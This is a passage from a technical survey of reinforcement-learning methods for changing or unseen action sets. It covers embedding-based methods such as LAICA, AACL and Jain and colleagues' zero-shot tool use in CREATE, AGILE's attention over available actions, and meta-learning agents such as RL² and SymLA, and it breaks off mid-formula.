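Tennenholtz and Mannor proved a link between contexts and effects. Suppose the context is the next state, and a group of actions differ by less than ε in how strongly they are associated with each next state (measured on a logarithmic scale). Treating the whole group as one action then changes the value of a policy by at most 6γε/(1 − γ)⁴. With γ = 0.9 this is 54,000ε, although no policy in their setting can be worth more than 10. The bound could be tighter. The proof sums tγᵗ over all steps t, which gives γ/(1 − γ)², so a bound of about 90ε would hold when ε is small. More importantly, the theorem does not cover the experiments, which used neighbouring actions as the context.

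### Why a new action still needs trials

Suppose the robot on the track gets a new command that moves it right by half the usual distance. The natural embedding for this command is 0.5. With that embedding, the robot would use the command 38% of the time in the situation described earlier, so the internal policy can work with a new action without being changed.

The decoder is not, because it has no vector for the new command, just as the Breakout network had no row for a fifth command. A random vector may be worse than none. If it happens to be 0.5 and the command actually moves the robot left, a robot that should be going right will move left 39% of the time instead of 1%. Only recorded uses of the command can correct the vector, and PG-RA gets these from the agent's own trials.

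Act2Vec can learn a vector for a new action without the agent trying it, but only if someone has used the action in a demonstration. Rotating all the action and context vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so retraining on the new demonstrations may produce equally good embeddings with a different orientation. A network trained on the old embeddings would not work properly with the new ones. Inverse-dynamics embeddings have the same problem, since g and the decoder can rotate together. A method for growing action sets therefore has to keep the existing embeddings roughly in place while it adds new ones.

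### Action sets that grow

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* extends PG-RA to this case. It models the problem as a lifelong Markov decision process, which starts with no actions. Before each episode, a new batch of actions may join the existing ones. Every possible action has a position e in a hidden space, but the agent sees only labels such as "action 57". The states, the rewards and the effect of each action stay the same throughout.

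The paper's assumption that nearby actions have similar effects takes the form

Σ |P(s′ | s, e) − P(s′ | s, e′)| ≤ ρ ‖e − e′‖,

where the sum runs over next states and ρ limits how fast the effects can change. Let εₖ be the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest one available after k changes, and let no reward be larger than R in size. The best policy for the available actions then falls short of the best policy for all possible actions by at most

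γρεₖR / (1 − γ)².

With ρ = 0.1, εₖ = 0.5, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 4.5, and returns range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 495, which is useless because returns range from −100 to 100. If new actions keep arriving from every part of the hidden space, εₖ and the shortfall both shrink towards zero.

An agent also loses reward if its decoder is inaccurate. To measure this, take an action a, look at the move it causes, and let g and the decoder name an action â that might have caused the same move. If the outcomes of a and â never differ by more than δₖ²/2 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the bound becomes

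γ(ρεₖ + δₖ)R / (1 − γ)².

A divergence of only 0.005 corresponds to δₖ = 0.1, which adds 9 to the 4.5 in the example. The bound requires a limit on the worst error over all states and actions, but training reduces only the average error over the moves the agent has recorded, so δₖ can't be determined from a trained agent.

The paper's algorithm, LAICA (lifelong adaptation and improvement for changing actions), follows the same division between decoder and policy. When new actions arrive, it

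1. keeps the old internal policy, decoder and network g,
2. adds a vector to the decoder for each new action,
3. has the agent take random actions from the enlarged set and records the moves,
4. trains g and the decoder on these moves, without using rewards, and
5. freezes the decoder and improves the internal policy with rewards until the next change.

The decoder grows with the action set, so only the internal policy and g keep a fixed number of parameters. In this version, g outputs a distribution over points instead of a single point, and a penalty keeps that distribution close to a standard normal.

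The researchers tested LAICA on a maze with 256 actions and on the same collections of tutorials and tools. They split each action set at random into five equal parts and released one part at a time. After each release, the agent gathered 500 random episodes in the maze or 2,000 in the recommenders. The better of two versions of LAICA performed almost twice as well as an agent that started from scratch after every change, and it had a similar lead over an ordinary network that kept its weights and got extra outputs. Some of this lead existed before any new actions arrived, because embeddings also speed up learning with the first set.

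The random split makes the test easier than many real changes would be. Each batch of tutorials has roughly the same mix of topics as the earlier ones, so most new tutorials are close to familiar ones. According to the paper, the method is unlikely to work well for tutorials on entirely new topics.

### Picking useful actions from a growing set

LAICA adds every new action to the set, so the agent spends time exploring useless ones. *Action Pick-up in Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Li et al., 2023) tries to filter the new actions first, using the best policy for the old set as a guide.

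In the experiments, the agent moves around a plane, and each action causes a movement with known coordinates (x, y). The program takes the old policy's shortest route to the goal and weights each action on it by how often it occurs, giving the most frequent one a weight of 1. It then adds pairs of weighted actions to form "ideal" actions. A new action's value is 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance from the nearest ideal action, and the program keeps new actions with above-average values.

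For example, if the route uses (1, 0) ten times and (0, 1) five times, the ideal action is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.5). A new diagonal move (1, 1) has a value of 0.67 and a new backward move (−1, 0) has 0.33, so the program keeps the diagonal move. A second version of the method groups the states on the route into clusters and pairs only actions from the same cluster, which takes less time.

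In a maze and on a slippery frozen lake, the filtered agents learnt faster than LAICA, but their learning curves were very close by the end. Part of the early lead came from removing duplicate actions from the first set, before the filter was used. Agents that kept the same number of new actions at random did worse, so the filter's selection seems to help in these tasks.

The filter favors actions similar to those the agent already takes, so in the example a leap of (5, 0) would have a value of only 0.20, although it might reach the goal much faster. Unlike LAICA, the method also needs the coordinates of each new action in advance. With those coordinates, one could place the action in a feature space directly.

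### Keeping old skills when actions come and go

LAICA optimizes performance only for the current action set. A robot that loses a finger and later gets it repaired also needs to remember how to use the full hand. Action-Adaptive Continual Learning (AACL), which Pan and colleagues published in June 2025, is meant for such cases and handles both expansion and contraction of the action set.

After each change, the program adds or masks decoder outputs, and the agent takes 10,000 random steps without reward. The program then trains the decoder and an encoder (the counterpart of g) on the recorded moves, with the same kind of loss as PG-RA. Finally, the policy trains on rewards for three to five million steps, depending on the game.

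To protect what the decoder learnt from earlier action sets, Pan and colleagues add a penalty to its loss:

(λ/2) Σⱼ Σₖ Fₖʲ (δₖ − δₖʲ)².

Here δₖ is a decoder weight, δₖʲ is the value it had after action set j, and Fₖʲ (the Fisher information) estimates how much the decoder's outputs for that set depend on that weight. The penalty therefore discourages changes to important weights while letting unimportant ones change freely. It does not apply to the encoder or the policy. Extending it to the encoder made the results slightly worse, and removing it altogether lowered the average return from 0.90 to 0.86 in expansion and from 0.80 to 0.73 in contraction.

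Those figures come from MiniGrid, a simple grid world in which the agent had three, five or seven movement actions. The other environments were Bigfish, where a fish eats smaller fish (three, five or nine actions), and the Atari game Atlantis, where the player defends a city with cannons (two, three or four actions). The table gives the average return over all three action sets after the agent had trained on each in turn. The last column gives the return of an agent that could practise with all three sets throughout, which Pan and colleagues treat as an upper limit.

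| Environment and change | AACL | Best of six other methods | Access to all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, expansion | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, contraction | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Bigfish, expansion | 18.3 | 17.7 | 24.8 |
| Bigfish, contraction | 10.0 | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| Atlantis, expansion | 59,498 | 51,312 | 296,949 |
| Atlantis, contraction | 32,818 | 19,541 | 296,949 |

AACL had the highest average in every row, even though the other methods knew the largest action set from the start. Its lead in expansion was small, and in Bigfish it was well within the margin of error. The clearest gains were in contraction, where no new actions appear and the difficulty is remembering old ones. In Atlantis, AACL reached only a fifth of the upper limit in expansion and about a ninth in contraction.

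Pan and colleagues also measured forward transfer, the improvement on a later action set before the agent has trained with it. After training with three actions in MiniGrid, AACL's score on the seven-action task rose by 0.89. The agent could reach the goal in that task with the three actions it already had (turning left, turning right and moving forward), so the gain isn't evidence of zero-shot use of the four new ones. CLEAR, which replays old experience and has no action embeddings, improved by 0.87.

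The paper assumes that the best policies for two action sets give every shared action the same probability, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose. When an action set is expanded, all the old actions are shared, and their probabilities under the old set already add up to 1, so the best policy for the larger set would never use a new action. The experiments do not strictly meet this assumption, because in Atlantis an agent without the command to fire right cannot properly defend the left side of the city.

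Pan and colleagues did not test partial or complete changes to the action set. They suggest that an agent could replay stored experience after a complete change, and that after a partial change it would first need a way to detect which actions are new.

### How much a new action costs

All of these methods need some data about a new action before it becomes useful. The amounts below are what the researchers used, and the minimum may be much lower.

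| Method | Needed for a new action | Amount in the experiments | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-RA | Random trials at the start of training, with no procedure for later additions | 2,000 or 10,000 episodes | Decoder and g, then internal policy |
| Act2Vec | Demonstrations that include the action | From 3,000 to over 2 billion demonstrated actions | Action vectors, then the agent's network |
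| LAICA | Random trials after each change | 500 or 2,000 episodes | Decoder and g, then internal policy |
| Action Pick-up | Coordinates, a good policy for the old set, and trials | 10,000 or 50,000 recorded moves | As in LAICA |
| AACL | Random trials after each change | 10,000 steps, then 3 to 5 million with rewards | Encoder and decoder, then policy |

LAICA's 500 maze episodes last up to 150 steps each, which gives at most 75,000 steps, or about 290 trials of each action once all 256 are available. AACL's 10,000 steps give about 1,400 trials of each of the seven MiniGrid actions. Pan and colleagues did not tune the number of steps, and none of these papers looked for the smallest number that works.

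In principle, a program could find a new action's embedding from a single use, because a trained g turns any move into a point in embedding space. This would work only if the action had the same effect every time and that effect resembled one in g's training data. The internal policy could then use the action without further training on rewards, as in the example of the robot on the track. For a new action that resembles old ones, most of the millions of reward-based steps are probably unnecessary.

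The trials themselves may be the bigger problem outside a simulation. The agent tries new actions at random, before it knows anything about what they do, and ignores rewards and penalties while exploring. In a maze this wastes a few steps, but a robot that tries out a new blade this way could hurt someone. Jain and colleagues avoid blind trials during the task by using separate recordings.

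## Choosing unseen tools and skills without retraining

To measure zero-shot use, Jain and colleagues divided the actions into a training group, K, and a held-out group, U, with no overlap. The agent trains on action sets from K. In each test episode it gets an action set A from U, and the goal is a high expected return:

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], with A drawn from U and each action drawn from π(a | s, A).

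The training program cannot maximise this sum directly because it has no access to U. It maximises the same sum with A drawn from K, and the test measures how well the resulting performance transfers to U.

### Turning recordings into an embedding

Many of the experiments use the Chain REAction Tool Environment (CREATE), a two-dimensional physics puzzle that Jain and colleagues built. The agent steers a ball to a goal by placing tools such as ramps, trampolines, cannons and fans. To record a tool, a script throws a test ball at it 1,024 times, varying the angle, position and speed. Each recording is a list of seven ball positions. A tool's 1,024 recordings are then combined into one embedding, which in CREATE is a vector of 128 numbers.

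An autoencoder does the compression. It has an encoder, which squeezes data into a few numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the data from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over those numbers instead of fixed values. Jain and colleagues used a hierarchical version, which Edwards and Storkey had published in 2017. It works on two levels:

1. An encoder reads every recording of a tool, averages the results, and outputs a distribution over c, the tool's embedding.
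2. Another encoder reads a single recording together with c and outputs a distribution over z, a vector for that recording alone.
3. The decoder rebuilds the recording from c, z and the ball's starting position.

For a tool with the set of recordings O = {o₁, …, oₙ}, training increases

E[ Σⱼ { ln p(oⱼ | zⱼ, c) − D(q(zⱼ | oⱼ, c) ‖ p(zⱼ | c)) } ] − D(q(c | O) ‖ p(c)).

The logarithm is larger when the decoder rebuilds the recording more accurately. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the two D terms penalise differences between the encoders' distributions, q, and the reference distributions, p. Without these penalties, the network could place the embeddings anywhere.

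Two levels help with a tool like a cannon, which catches the ball and fires it in a set direction, wherever the ball came from. All 1,024 recordings share that direction, so the model can efficiently store it once in c and leave the details of each throw to the z vectors. An ordinary autoencoder compresses each recording separately, and averaging the results may lose what the recordings have in common. When Jain and colleagues plotted the embeddings of held-out tools, those from the hierarchical version were grouped by tool type, such as cannon or bucket, much more clearly than those from the ordinary version.

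To embed a new tool, the program runs the trained encoder on recordings of the tool and uses the centre of the distribution over c, without changing any weights. The embedding does not depend on rewards, so the same one can be used for every puzzle in CREATE.

Videos of the ball worked about as well as lists of its positions, so the kind of recording seems to matter little. Jain and colleagues also trained an encoder on recordings of the test tools and found a negligible difference from the ordinary encoder, which was trained without them.

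### Guarding against overfitting

The policy chooses a tool with the softmax formula given earlier. In CREATE, another network decides where to put the tool, taking in only the state and not the chosen tool. A version that also took in the tool did about equally well, even though a ramp and a cannon would seem to belong in different places.

A policy that takes embeddings as input can still come to rely on particular tools. Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement-learning agent affects what data it trains on through its own choices. If it starts to favour one trampoline, most of its later experience will involve that trampoline, so it may learn a lot about one point in embedding space and little about the rest.

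One of the three remedies Jain and colleagues used was to give the agent only a random subset of the training actions in each training episode. In CREATE, the subset has 50 of about 1,050 tools, so any particular tool is missing from about 95% of episodes.

They also reward the agent for spreading its choices. With a bonus of weight β, the training objective becomes

E[ R + βH ], where H = −Σ π(a | s, A) ln π(a | s, A), with A drawn from K.

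The entropy H is 0 if the agent always picks the same tool and ln 50 ≈ 3.9 if it is equally likely to pick any of 50. In CREATE, β was 0.005, so the bonus for the choice of tool was at most 0.02 per step, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal.

The last remedy, taken from supervised learning, was to set aside a quarter of the actions for validation. The researchers tested the agent on these actions throughout training and kept the version that did best. They tuned β and the size of the subsets the same way. They did not use the test actions for any of these choices.

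### Four environments

The four environments differ in what an action is and in what the recordings show. In each one, about half the actions were for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

| Environment | Task | Actions | Recordings of each action | Actions per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Reach a goal through the one gap in a lava wall | 1,024 skills, each a sequence of five moves | Paths of an agent using the skill on an empty grid | 50 | 40 million |
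| Recommender | Get clicks from a simulated user | 10,000 products | None (the simulator supplies 16 features) | 500 | 40 million |
| CREATE | Steer a ball to a goal, in 12 different puzzles | 2,111 tools | Paths of a test ball | 50 | 60 million |
| Shape Stacking | Build a tall, stable tower | 810 shapes | Pictures from different viewpoints | 20 | 3 million |

The recordings in the grid world show where a skill takes the agent, but they contain no lava. The policy has to learn from its training skills that a path through the lava wall ends the episode, and it can then apply this to a skill it has never used. A recording therefore doesn't have to show a danger, as long as it shows the property that makes the action dangerous and the policy has learned the connection in training.

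In the main CREATE experiments, the unseen tools are fairly similar to the training tools. The researchers split most kinds of tool by angle, keeping tools at least 15° apart, so a typical test tool is a familiar kind of ramp set at a new angle. In Shape Stacking, the test shapes are familiar kinds in new sizes.

### Results on unseen actions

Jain and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives on three of the CREATE puzzles and one task from each of the other environments. Their method did best with unseen actions on all six tasks. It also did well on most of the nine remaining puzzles.

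Replacing the hierarchical autoencoder with an ordinary one lowered performance on both training and unseen actions. Poor embeddings evidently make a task harder to learn as well as harder to transfer.

A Wolpertinger-style agent, which outputs a point in embedding space and takes the nearest action, struggled even with the training actions. Jain and colleagues suggest that distances between embeddings do not reflect which differences between actions matter for the task. For example, two ramps might be similar in length, friction and bounce but tilt in opposite directions. If their embeddings are close, a small error in the agent's point can select the wrong ramp and send the ball the wrong way. A network that scores each ramp can learn to give more weight to the tilt.

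The remaining alternative was an ordinary network with one output per training action. When it faced new tools, a program replaced its choice with the nearest new tool. This agent did very well in training but badly in the test, so a high training score does not show that an agent can handle new actions.

The researchers then removed the measures against overfitting. Without random subsets, the agent did better on training actions, since its preferred tools were always available, but worse on unseen ones. Removing the entropy bonus usually hurt performance on both. In the recommender, it mostly hurt performance on unseen products, because the agent came to rely on certain training products. In some environments, the ablated agents' validation scores fell while their training scores were still rising, a problem that selection on validation actions is meant to catch.

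In the recommender, a user's chance of clicking depends on how well the product's features match the user's, plus a product-specific constant hidden from the agent. Training on other products could not reveal a new product's constant. When the researchers added the constant to the features, every method improved, both in training and in the test.

The agent's failures in CREATE and Shape Stacking came partly from perception and partly from judgement. In CREATE, it sometimes put the right tool slightly in the wrong place, or the embedding of a conveyor belt had the wrong direction. More recordings might correct the embedding. In Shape Stacking, the agent sometimes started with a tall pyramid, on which nothing else would balance. The pyramid's shape was presumably clear from the pictures, but the agent chose it for the immediate gain in height.

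### Tools less like the training tools

To examine the effect of distance from the training tools, Jain and colleagues generated 7,566 tools that differed by as little as 3° and trained the policy on 762 of them, at least 15° apart. In three CREATE puzzles, they then separately increased the smallest angle between a test tool and its nearest training tool, the smallest distance between their embeddings, and the share of unseen tools in the action set. Success declined gradually in every case.

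This gradual decline is reassuring, but the evidence is limited in two ways. The researchers trained the encoder for this experiment on all 7,566 tools, including the test tools, so the decline almost entirely reflects the policy's errors rather than the encoder's. The results are also averages over many episodes, which can decline gradually even if the agent handles most new tools well and a few very badly.

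A harder experiment in CREATE held out whole classes of tool. The agent trained with ramps, trampolines, balls, bouncy balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, and was tested with triangles, bouncy triangles, levers, fans, conveyor belts and funnels. The gap between training and test performance widened, but the agent still had reasonable success in the three puzzles because the test ball's path describes all these tools in the same terms. For example, a conveyor belt and a tilted ramp can both send a ball to the right.

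The same experiment failed in Shape Stacking, where an agent trained with domes, rectangles, capsules, triangles, arches and spheres did poorly with cylinders, tetrahedra, cubes, cones and two kinds of angled shape. Jain and colleagues think six classes were too few to learn from. The recordings may also have contributed. A ball's path shows a tool's effect directly, but a picture shows only a shape, so the policy has to infer how that shape will rest on others.

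Even these classes were not wholly new to the researchers' procedure, because the validation tools came from the same classes as the test tools. The researchers therefore selected the version of the agent that performed best with other fans and funnels. Someone who deploys an agent before a new class of tool exists cannot select a version this way and can expect somewhat worse results.

*Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning* (2026) contains a theorem, for agents that call software tools, that helps to explain why more training tools sometimes help and sometimes do not. Like the Lipschitz bound for values, it limits how much worse an agent can do on a new tool than on a similar familiar one:

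expected error on unseen tools ≤ expected error on their nearest training tools + C(δ + ε).

Here δ is the distance from the unseen tools to the region of embedding space that the training tools occupy. The covering radius, ε, measures the gaps between training tools inside that region, and C is a constant. Adding ramps at in-between angles shrinks ε but leaves δ unchanged. To reduce δ, the designers need new kinds of training tools. In the experiments with held-out classes, δ was probably the main problem. Jain and colleagues likewise recommend using more numerous and more diverse training actions.

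### The cost of retraining

Using new tools zero-shot is worthwhile only if training an agent on them would take many steps. Jain and colleagues tested this on Push, a CREATE puzzle in which one ball has to knock another towards the goal. They chose one set of new tools and counted how many training steps other agents needed to match the zero-shot result.

| Starting point | Steps needed to match the zero-shot agent |
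|---|---|
| New network with one output per tool | About 3 million |
| New network that scores tools by their embeddings | About 3 million |
| Trained network with one output per tool and a new last layer | Over 1 million |

Replacing the network's last layer preserves what it has learnt about the puzzle but discards everything it has learnt about tools. When the researchers instead continued to train the zero-shot agent on the new tools, it improved quickly and soon reached the best performance they saw. The agent can therefore use a new toolkit immediately and then improve through fine-tuning, provided its weights can be updated.

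The comparison counts only the steps taken after the new tools arrive. It leaves out the zero-shot agent's original training in CREATE, which took 60 million steps, enough to train about 20 agents from scratch. That training is worthwhile only when tools change often, as in a shop with new stock every morning rather than a factory that changes its tools once a decade. The agent also needs recordings of each tool. At 1,024 throws per tool, a set of 50 tools takes 51,200 throws, which are much easier to produce in a simulator than in a laboratory.

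### Actions that need other actions

A nail is useful for hanging a picture only if a hammer is also available. The policy described so far would not account for this because it scores each action independently.

*Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) treats the list of available actions as part of the state. If a robot's observations leave out which tools it has, two situations that call for different plans look identical, and the observations are no longer Markov. The paper's method, AGILE (action graph for interdependence learning), scores each action using the whole list.

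It does so with attention, an operation that mixes information from several items and learns how much weight each should get. For every action i, the program joins the embedding and the state into a vector nᵢ. In simplified form, a layer of the network then computes

eᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W nⱼ,

where W is a matrix of learnt weights and αᵢⱼ is the attention that action i pays to action j. For each i, the attention weights sum to 1. AGILE uses two such layers, then averages the new vectors into a summary of the list, ē. The final score is f(eᵢ′, s, ē).

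Suppose the toolbox holds a nail, a hammer, some tape and a hook, and the network rates the hammer's relevance to the nail at 3 and that of the tape and the hook at 0. If we ignore the nail's attention to itself, a softmax turns these ratings into weights of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The nail's new vector then consists mostly of information about the hammer, and the policy can learn to score such a vector highly. Without the hammer, the tape and the hook get 50% each, which changes the nail's vector and its score.

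AGILE is permutation invariant, like the simpler policy, because sums and averages do not depend on order.

#### Digging, igniting and recommending

One test uses a grid with two rivers of lava, one orange and one pink. The agent always has five of its seven skills, and the program draws the other two at random from four that include digging orange lava and digging pink lava. To take the short cut, the agent has to step into the lava and dig on the next move, or it dies. Each digging skill is available in half of the episodes, but the policy that scores actions independently cannot distinguish those episodes from the others when it scores the step into the lava, and it learnt to take the long way round every time. AGILE took the short cut when it had the right skill. This grid has no unseen actions, so it tests only how the agent responds to changes in which skills are available.

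The researchers also modified CREATE so that most tools do nothing until an activator touches them. A cannon needs fire, and a trampoline needs a spring. Each episode offers two of the five activators and 23 ordinary tools. With unseen tools, AGILE did better than both the policy that scores tools independently and networks with fixed outputs. It also did 30–50% better than versions of itself that used only a summary of the list of available tools. A summary must encode every possible pairing of tool and activator in one vector, while attention produces a separate representation of the list for each tool. The attention weights fit this explanation. When the agent chose a spring, the spring's attention went to tools it could activate, such as the trampoline.

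Simpler relations between actions required a less complex method. In recommender tests, the agent had to assemble a list of six items, and it scored best by choosing items from one main category that differed in a detail such as colour. It mostly needed to know which category was the most common, and a summary can express that. The advantage over the summary versions was 5–20% in these tests. One test used records of real users. Of the 58 items in its test period, 28 were new and 30 had also been in the training period.

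Two features of AGILE limit what it can do with new actions. First, it compares every action with every other, so the original CREATE's 50 tools per episode would need four times as many comparisons as the modified version's 25, and a shop with a million products would have to shortlist them first. Second, the activators have no recordings, because balls thrown at an activator such as fire pass straight through and reveal nothing about it. Each of the five activators instead has a fixed label, which is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. A sixth activator would have no position, much like the fifth command in Breakout. The agent can use an unseen cannon with familiar fire, but these experiments give no reason to think it could use an unseen kind of fire.

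### Working from fewer recordings

In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) criticise earlier methods for needing too many recordings of each new tool, such as 1,024 throws of a ball at it. They offer an alternative for cases where recordings are few.

The hierarchical autoencoder averages over recordings. If the recordings are independent, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so cutting 1,024 recordings to 16 makes the error eight times as large. The embeddings of two different tools may then overlap, and a policy trained on precise embeddings may respond wrongly to noisy ones.

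Action Generalization from Limited Observations (AGLO) still learns embeddings and a policy separately, but changes how it learns each. Its embeddings are discriminative, so training pushes different actions apart instead of only reconstructing the recordings. The policy then trains on synthetic embeddings as well as real ones, which exposes it to more variety than the training actions provide. Alchihabi and colleagues report that AGLO clearly outperformed earlier zero-shot methods on several benchmarks when few recordings were available.

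Both changes have limits. Pushing embeddings apart helps distinguish two tools only if their few recordings differ. Synthetic embeddings can make the policy less sensitive to blurring and fill in gaps between the training tools, but they add no information about other kinds of tool. In terms of the theorem above, they may reduce the effect of ε and do little about δ.

### Unseen tools for robots and language models

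By 2026, robotics researchers were testing unseen tools in a somewhat different sense. A robot chooses from the same motor commands whatever it is holding, so a new hammer is a new object in its surroundings rather than a new action. "Pick the hammer" is an action only for a higher-level program that chooses among tools and leaves the movements to another program. Success in both kinds of test still depends on whether knowledge about familiar tools carries over to new ones.

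*SimToolReal* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to move randomly generated simple objects into random positions, without any real tools, then tested it on unseen tools using movements that people had demonstrated. As training went on, the reward with simple objects and the progress with unseen tools rose together. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found overfitting when they left out the random subsets. *SimToolReal* probably avoided this because its supply of training objects is unlimited, so the policy cannot rely on a few of them. However, any two curves that rise during training will correlate, so the match does not prove that the simple objects cover everything a real tool requires.

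*HumanoidToolBench* (2026) found larger losses. It tested GR00T N1.7, a model for controlling humanoid robots, after training on 1,593 demonstrations. Each scene contained a suitable tool and decoys, and the researchers counted how often the robot touched the suitable tool first. When they replaced a familiar tool with an unseen one that could do the same job, the rate fell from 85% to 74% in a task of moving a ball and from 59% to 36% in a task of retrieving it. With 100 episodes per condition, the smaller drop might be luck, but the larger one is very unlikely to be.

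In the retrieval task, the model's internal representations of the unseen tools mostly formed separate groups from those of the familiar ones, even though the hooks could all do the same things and differed in shape and surface. The model learns about a tool from its appearance in the scene, while the agents in CREATE have recordings of its effects. An embedding of effects would have placed the new hooks near the old ones.

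Language models that call software tools, such as a search function or a calendar, face another form of this problem. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes using unseen tools as a matter of understanding documentation instead of memorising how to call particular tools. Documentation takes the place of the recordings here. Gorilla, one system in the survey, looks up the current documentation when it needs a tool, so it can adapt to changes in the tool without retraining.

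Documentation does not guarantee that a model will apply what it learnt with similar tools. *Toolcompass* (2026) tested language-model agents on tools from unseen applications, though many of the tools had familiar functions. After a standard form of reinforcement learning, the model's internal representations grouped tools by application rather than function. For example, an email program's search function would sit closer to its delete function than to a calendar's search function. This grouping is a poor basis for transfer, for the same reason that plain labels are. *Toolcompass* responds by steering the agent towards trying tools with relevant functions. The agent still tries tools during the task, so this is not strictly zero-shot use.

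### What someone has to supply

All of these results depend on conditions that someone has to set up. The experiments of Jain and colleagues require, among other things, a recording of every new action in the format the encoder was trained on. If the script in CREATE threw a heavier ball at the new tools than at the old ones, the embeddings would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the ball's weight. Even a perfect recording leaves out some properties, such as whether a tool breaks after ten uses, which a path of seven positions cannot show.

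Jain and colleagues assumed the recordings were already available and left automatic collection to future research. *A²-VLA* (2026) describes one way to do it for robots. An AI agent reconstructs the unseen tool in a simulator, estimates how the tool can be used, adapts existing demonstrations to it, and corrects its estimates when the simulated attempts fail. A separate policy that controls the real robot takes these estimates as input. The tasks included moving a keyring between pegs, cutting sand and fetching a plate. The method still requires trials, but mistakes in the simulator cause no physical damage. Its success must depend on the simulator's accuracy, since a blade that is too blunt in the reconstruction will seem useless for cutting.

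The task also has to stay the same. Agents that learnt to steer a ball with training tools were tested on new tools in the same puzzle with the same rewards. An agent can infer from a new fan's embedding which way the fan blows. But if the fan is next to a candle that must stay lit, and nothing in training depended on a flame, the agent has not learnt to choose another tool.

Finally, as Jain (2024) points out in *Decision Making in Complex Action Spaces*, all this work assumes that a separate system gives the agent a list of available actions. A person without a hammer may notice that a shoe would do, but the agents in these experiments would consider the shoe only if a person or another program had recorded it and added it to the list.

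## Recurrent agents that work out their controls by trial

An agent without recordings of a new action can still try it and remember the result. The methods that do this without changing the agent's weights come from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

### A learning procedure stored in memory

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published much the same design in the same month. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In RL² the update is

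hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁).

Here sₜ is the current state, aₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action and rₜ₋₁ is the reward it earned. The flag dₜ₋₁ is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The policy chooses the next action based on hₜ.

The agent plays several episodes of one task in a row, which later papers call a lifetime. It keeps its hidden state between episodes and clears it only when a new task starts. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over whole lifetimes, so it favors exploring in an early episode if that helps in later ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent stores what it learns about a new task in its hidden state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state.

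Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems with random reward probabilities. With 10 arms (the actions in a bandit problem) and 100 pulls, its total reward averaged 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical method for such problems, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index. The network could therefore represent the better procedure, but reinforcement learning had not found it. In small mazes, the agent took an average of 52 steps to find the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, although it occasionally forgot where the target was.

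Wang and colleagues ran a bandit experiment with 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. Arm 11 gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. The trained agent always pulled arm 11 first, then the arm its reward indicated. This is an efficient way to explore, but it depends on arm 11 being the informative one, as it was in every training lifetime. If someone renumbered the arms, the agent would presumably use the wrong arm's reward to choose its next pull.

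### Why memory alone does not cope with new controls

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a two-armed bandit whose first arm gives much higher rewards than the second throughout training. A recurrent agent learns to pull the first arm regardless of the rewards it receives. This policy is the best one for the training tasks, but the agent doesn't learn during its lifetime, so it fails when the second arm is better.

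Suppose the first arm gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls and the second on 10%, and a lifetime has 100 pulls. An agent that always pulls the first arm earns 90 on average. One that changes arms after five losses in a row averages less than 0.01 below that, because the good arm rarely loses five times in a row. Training therefore slightly favours ignoring losses. If the arms are swapped after training, the agent that ignores losses earns 10 on average and the one that changes arms earns about 84.

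An ordinary recurrent network can learn this bias because each entry of its hidden state and each output has its own weights. Training can set the first arm's weights so that its output is always high. The network also has a fixed number of outputs, so it can't use a third arm.

Kirsch and colleagues did not test their biased bandit argument experimentally, but other results support it. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always added up to 1 did worse when the probabilities were independent. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a meta-reinforcement-learning agent on 10,000 simulated walkers, always rewarding it for walking forward. When they rewarded it for crouching or walking backward instead, it failed to follow the new reward. The agent had been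 rewarded for the same behavior in every training task, so it had no need to learn from the reward during a lifetime.

### One small network for every connection

In an ordinary network layer, a single number, the weight, connects input a to output b. Kirsch and colleagues' solution, the symmetric learning agent (SymLA), replaces each of these numbers with a small recurrent network. Each small network has its own hidden state, h_ab, but they all share one set of weights, θ. An agent with four sensor readings and two actions has eight small networks, arranged in four rows and two columns.

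At each step, the small network in row a and column b receives

- the sensor reading oₐ,
- a number u_b, which is 1 if the agent has just taken action b and 0 otherwise,
- the last reward, r, and
- two messages, m_b and nₐ, which combine information from its column and its row.

It then updates its hidden state:

h_ab ← f_θ(h_ab, oₐ, u_b, r, m_b, nₐ).

The messages are sums over the hidden states:

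m_b = Σₐ F(h_ab) and nₐ = Σ_b G(h_ab),

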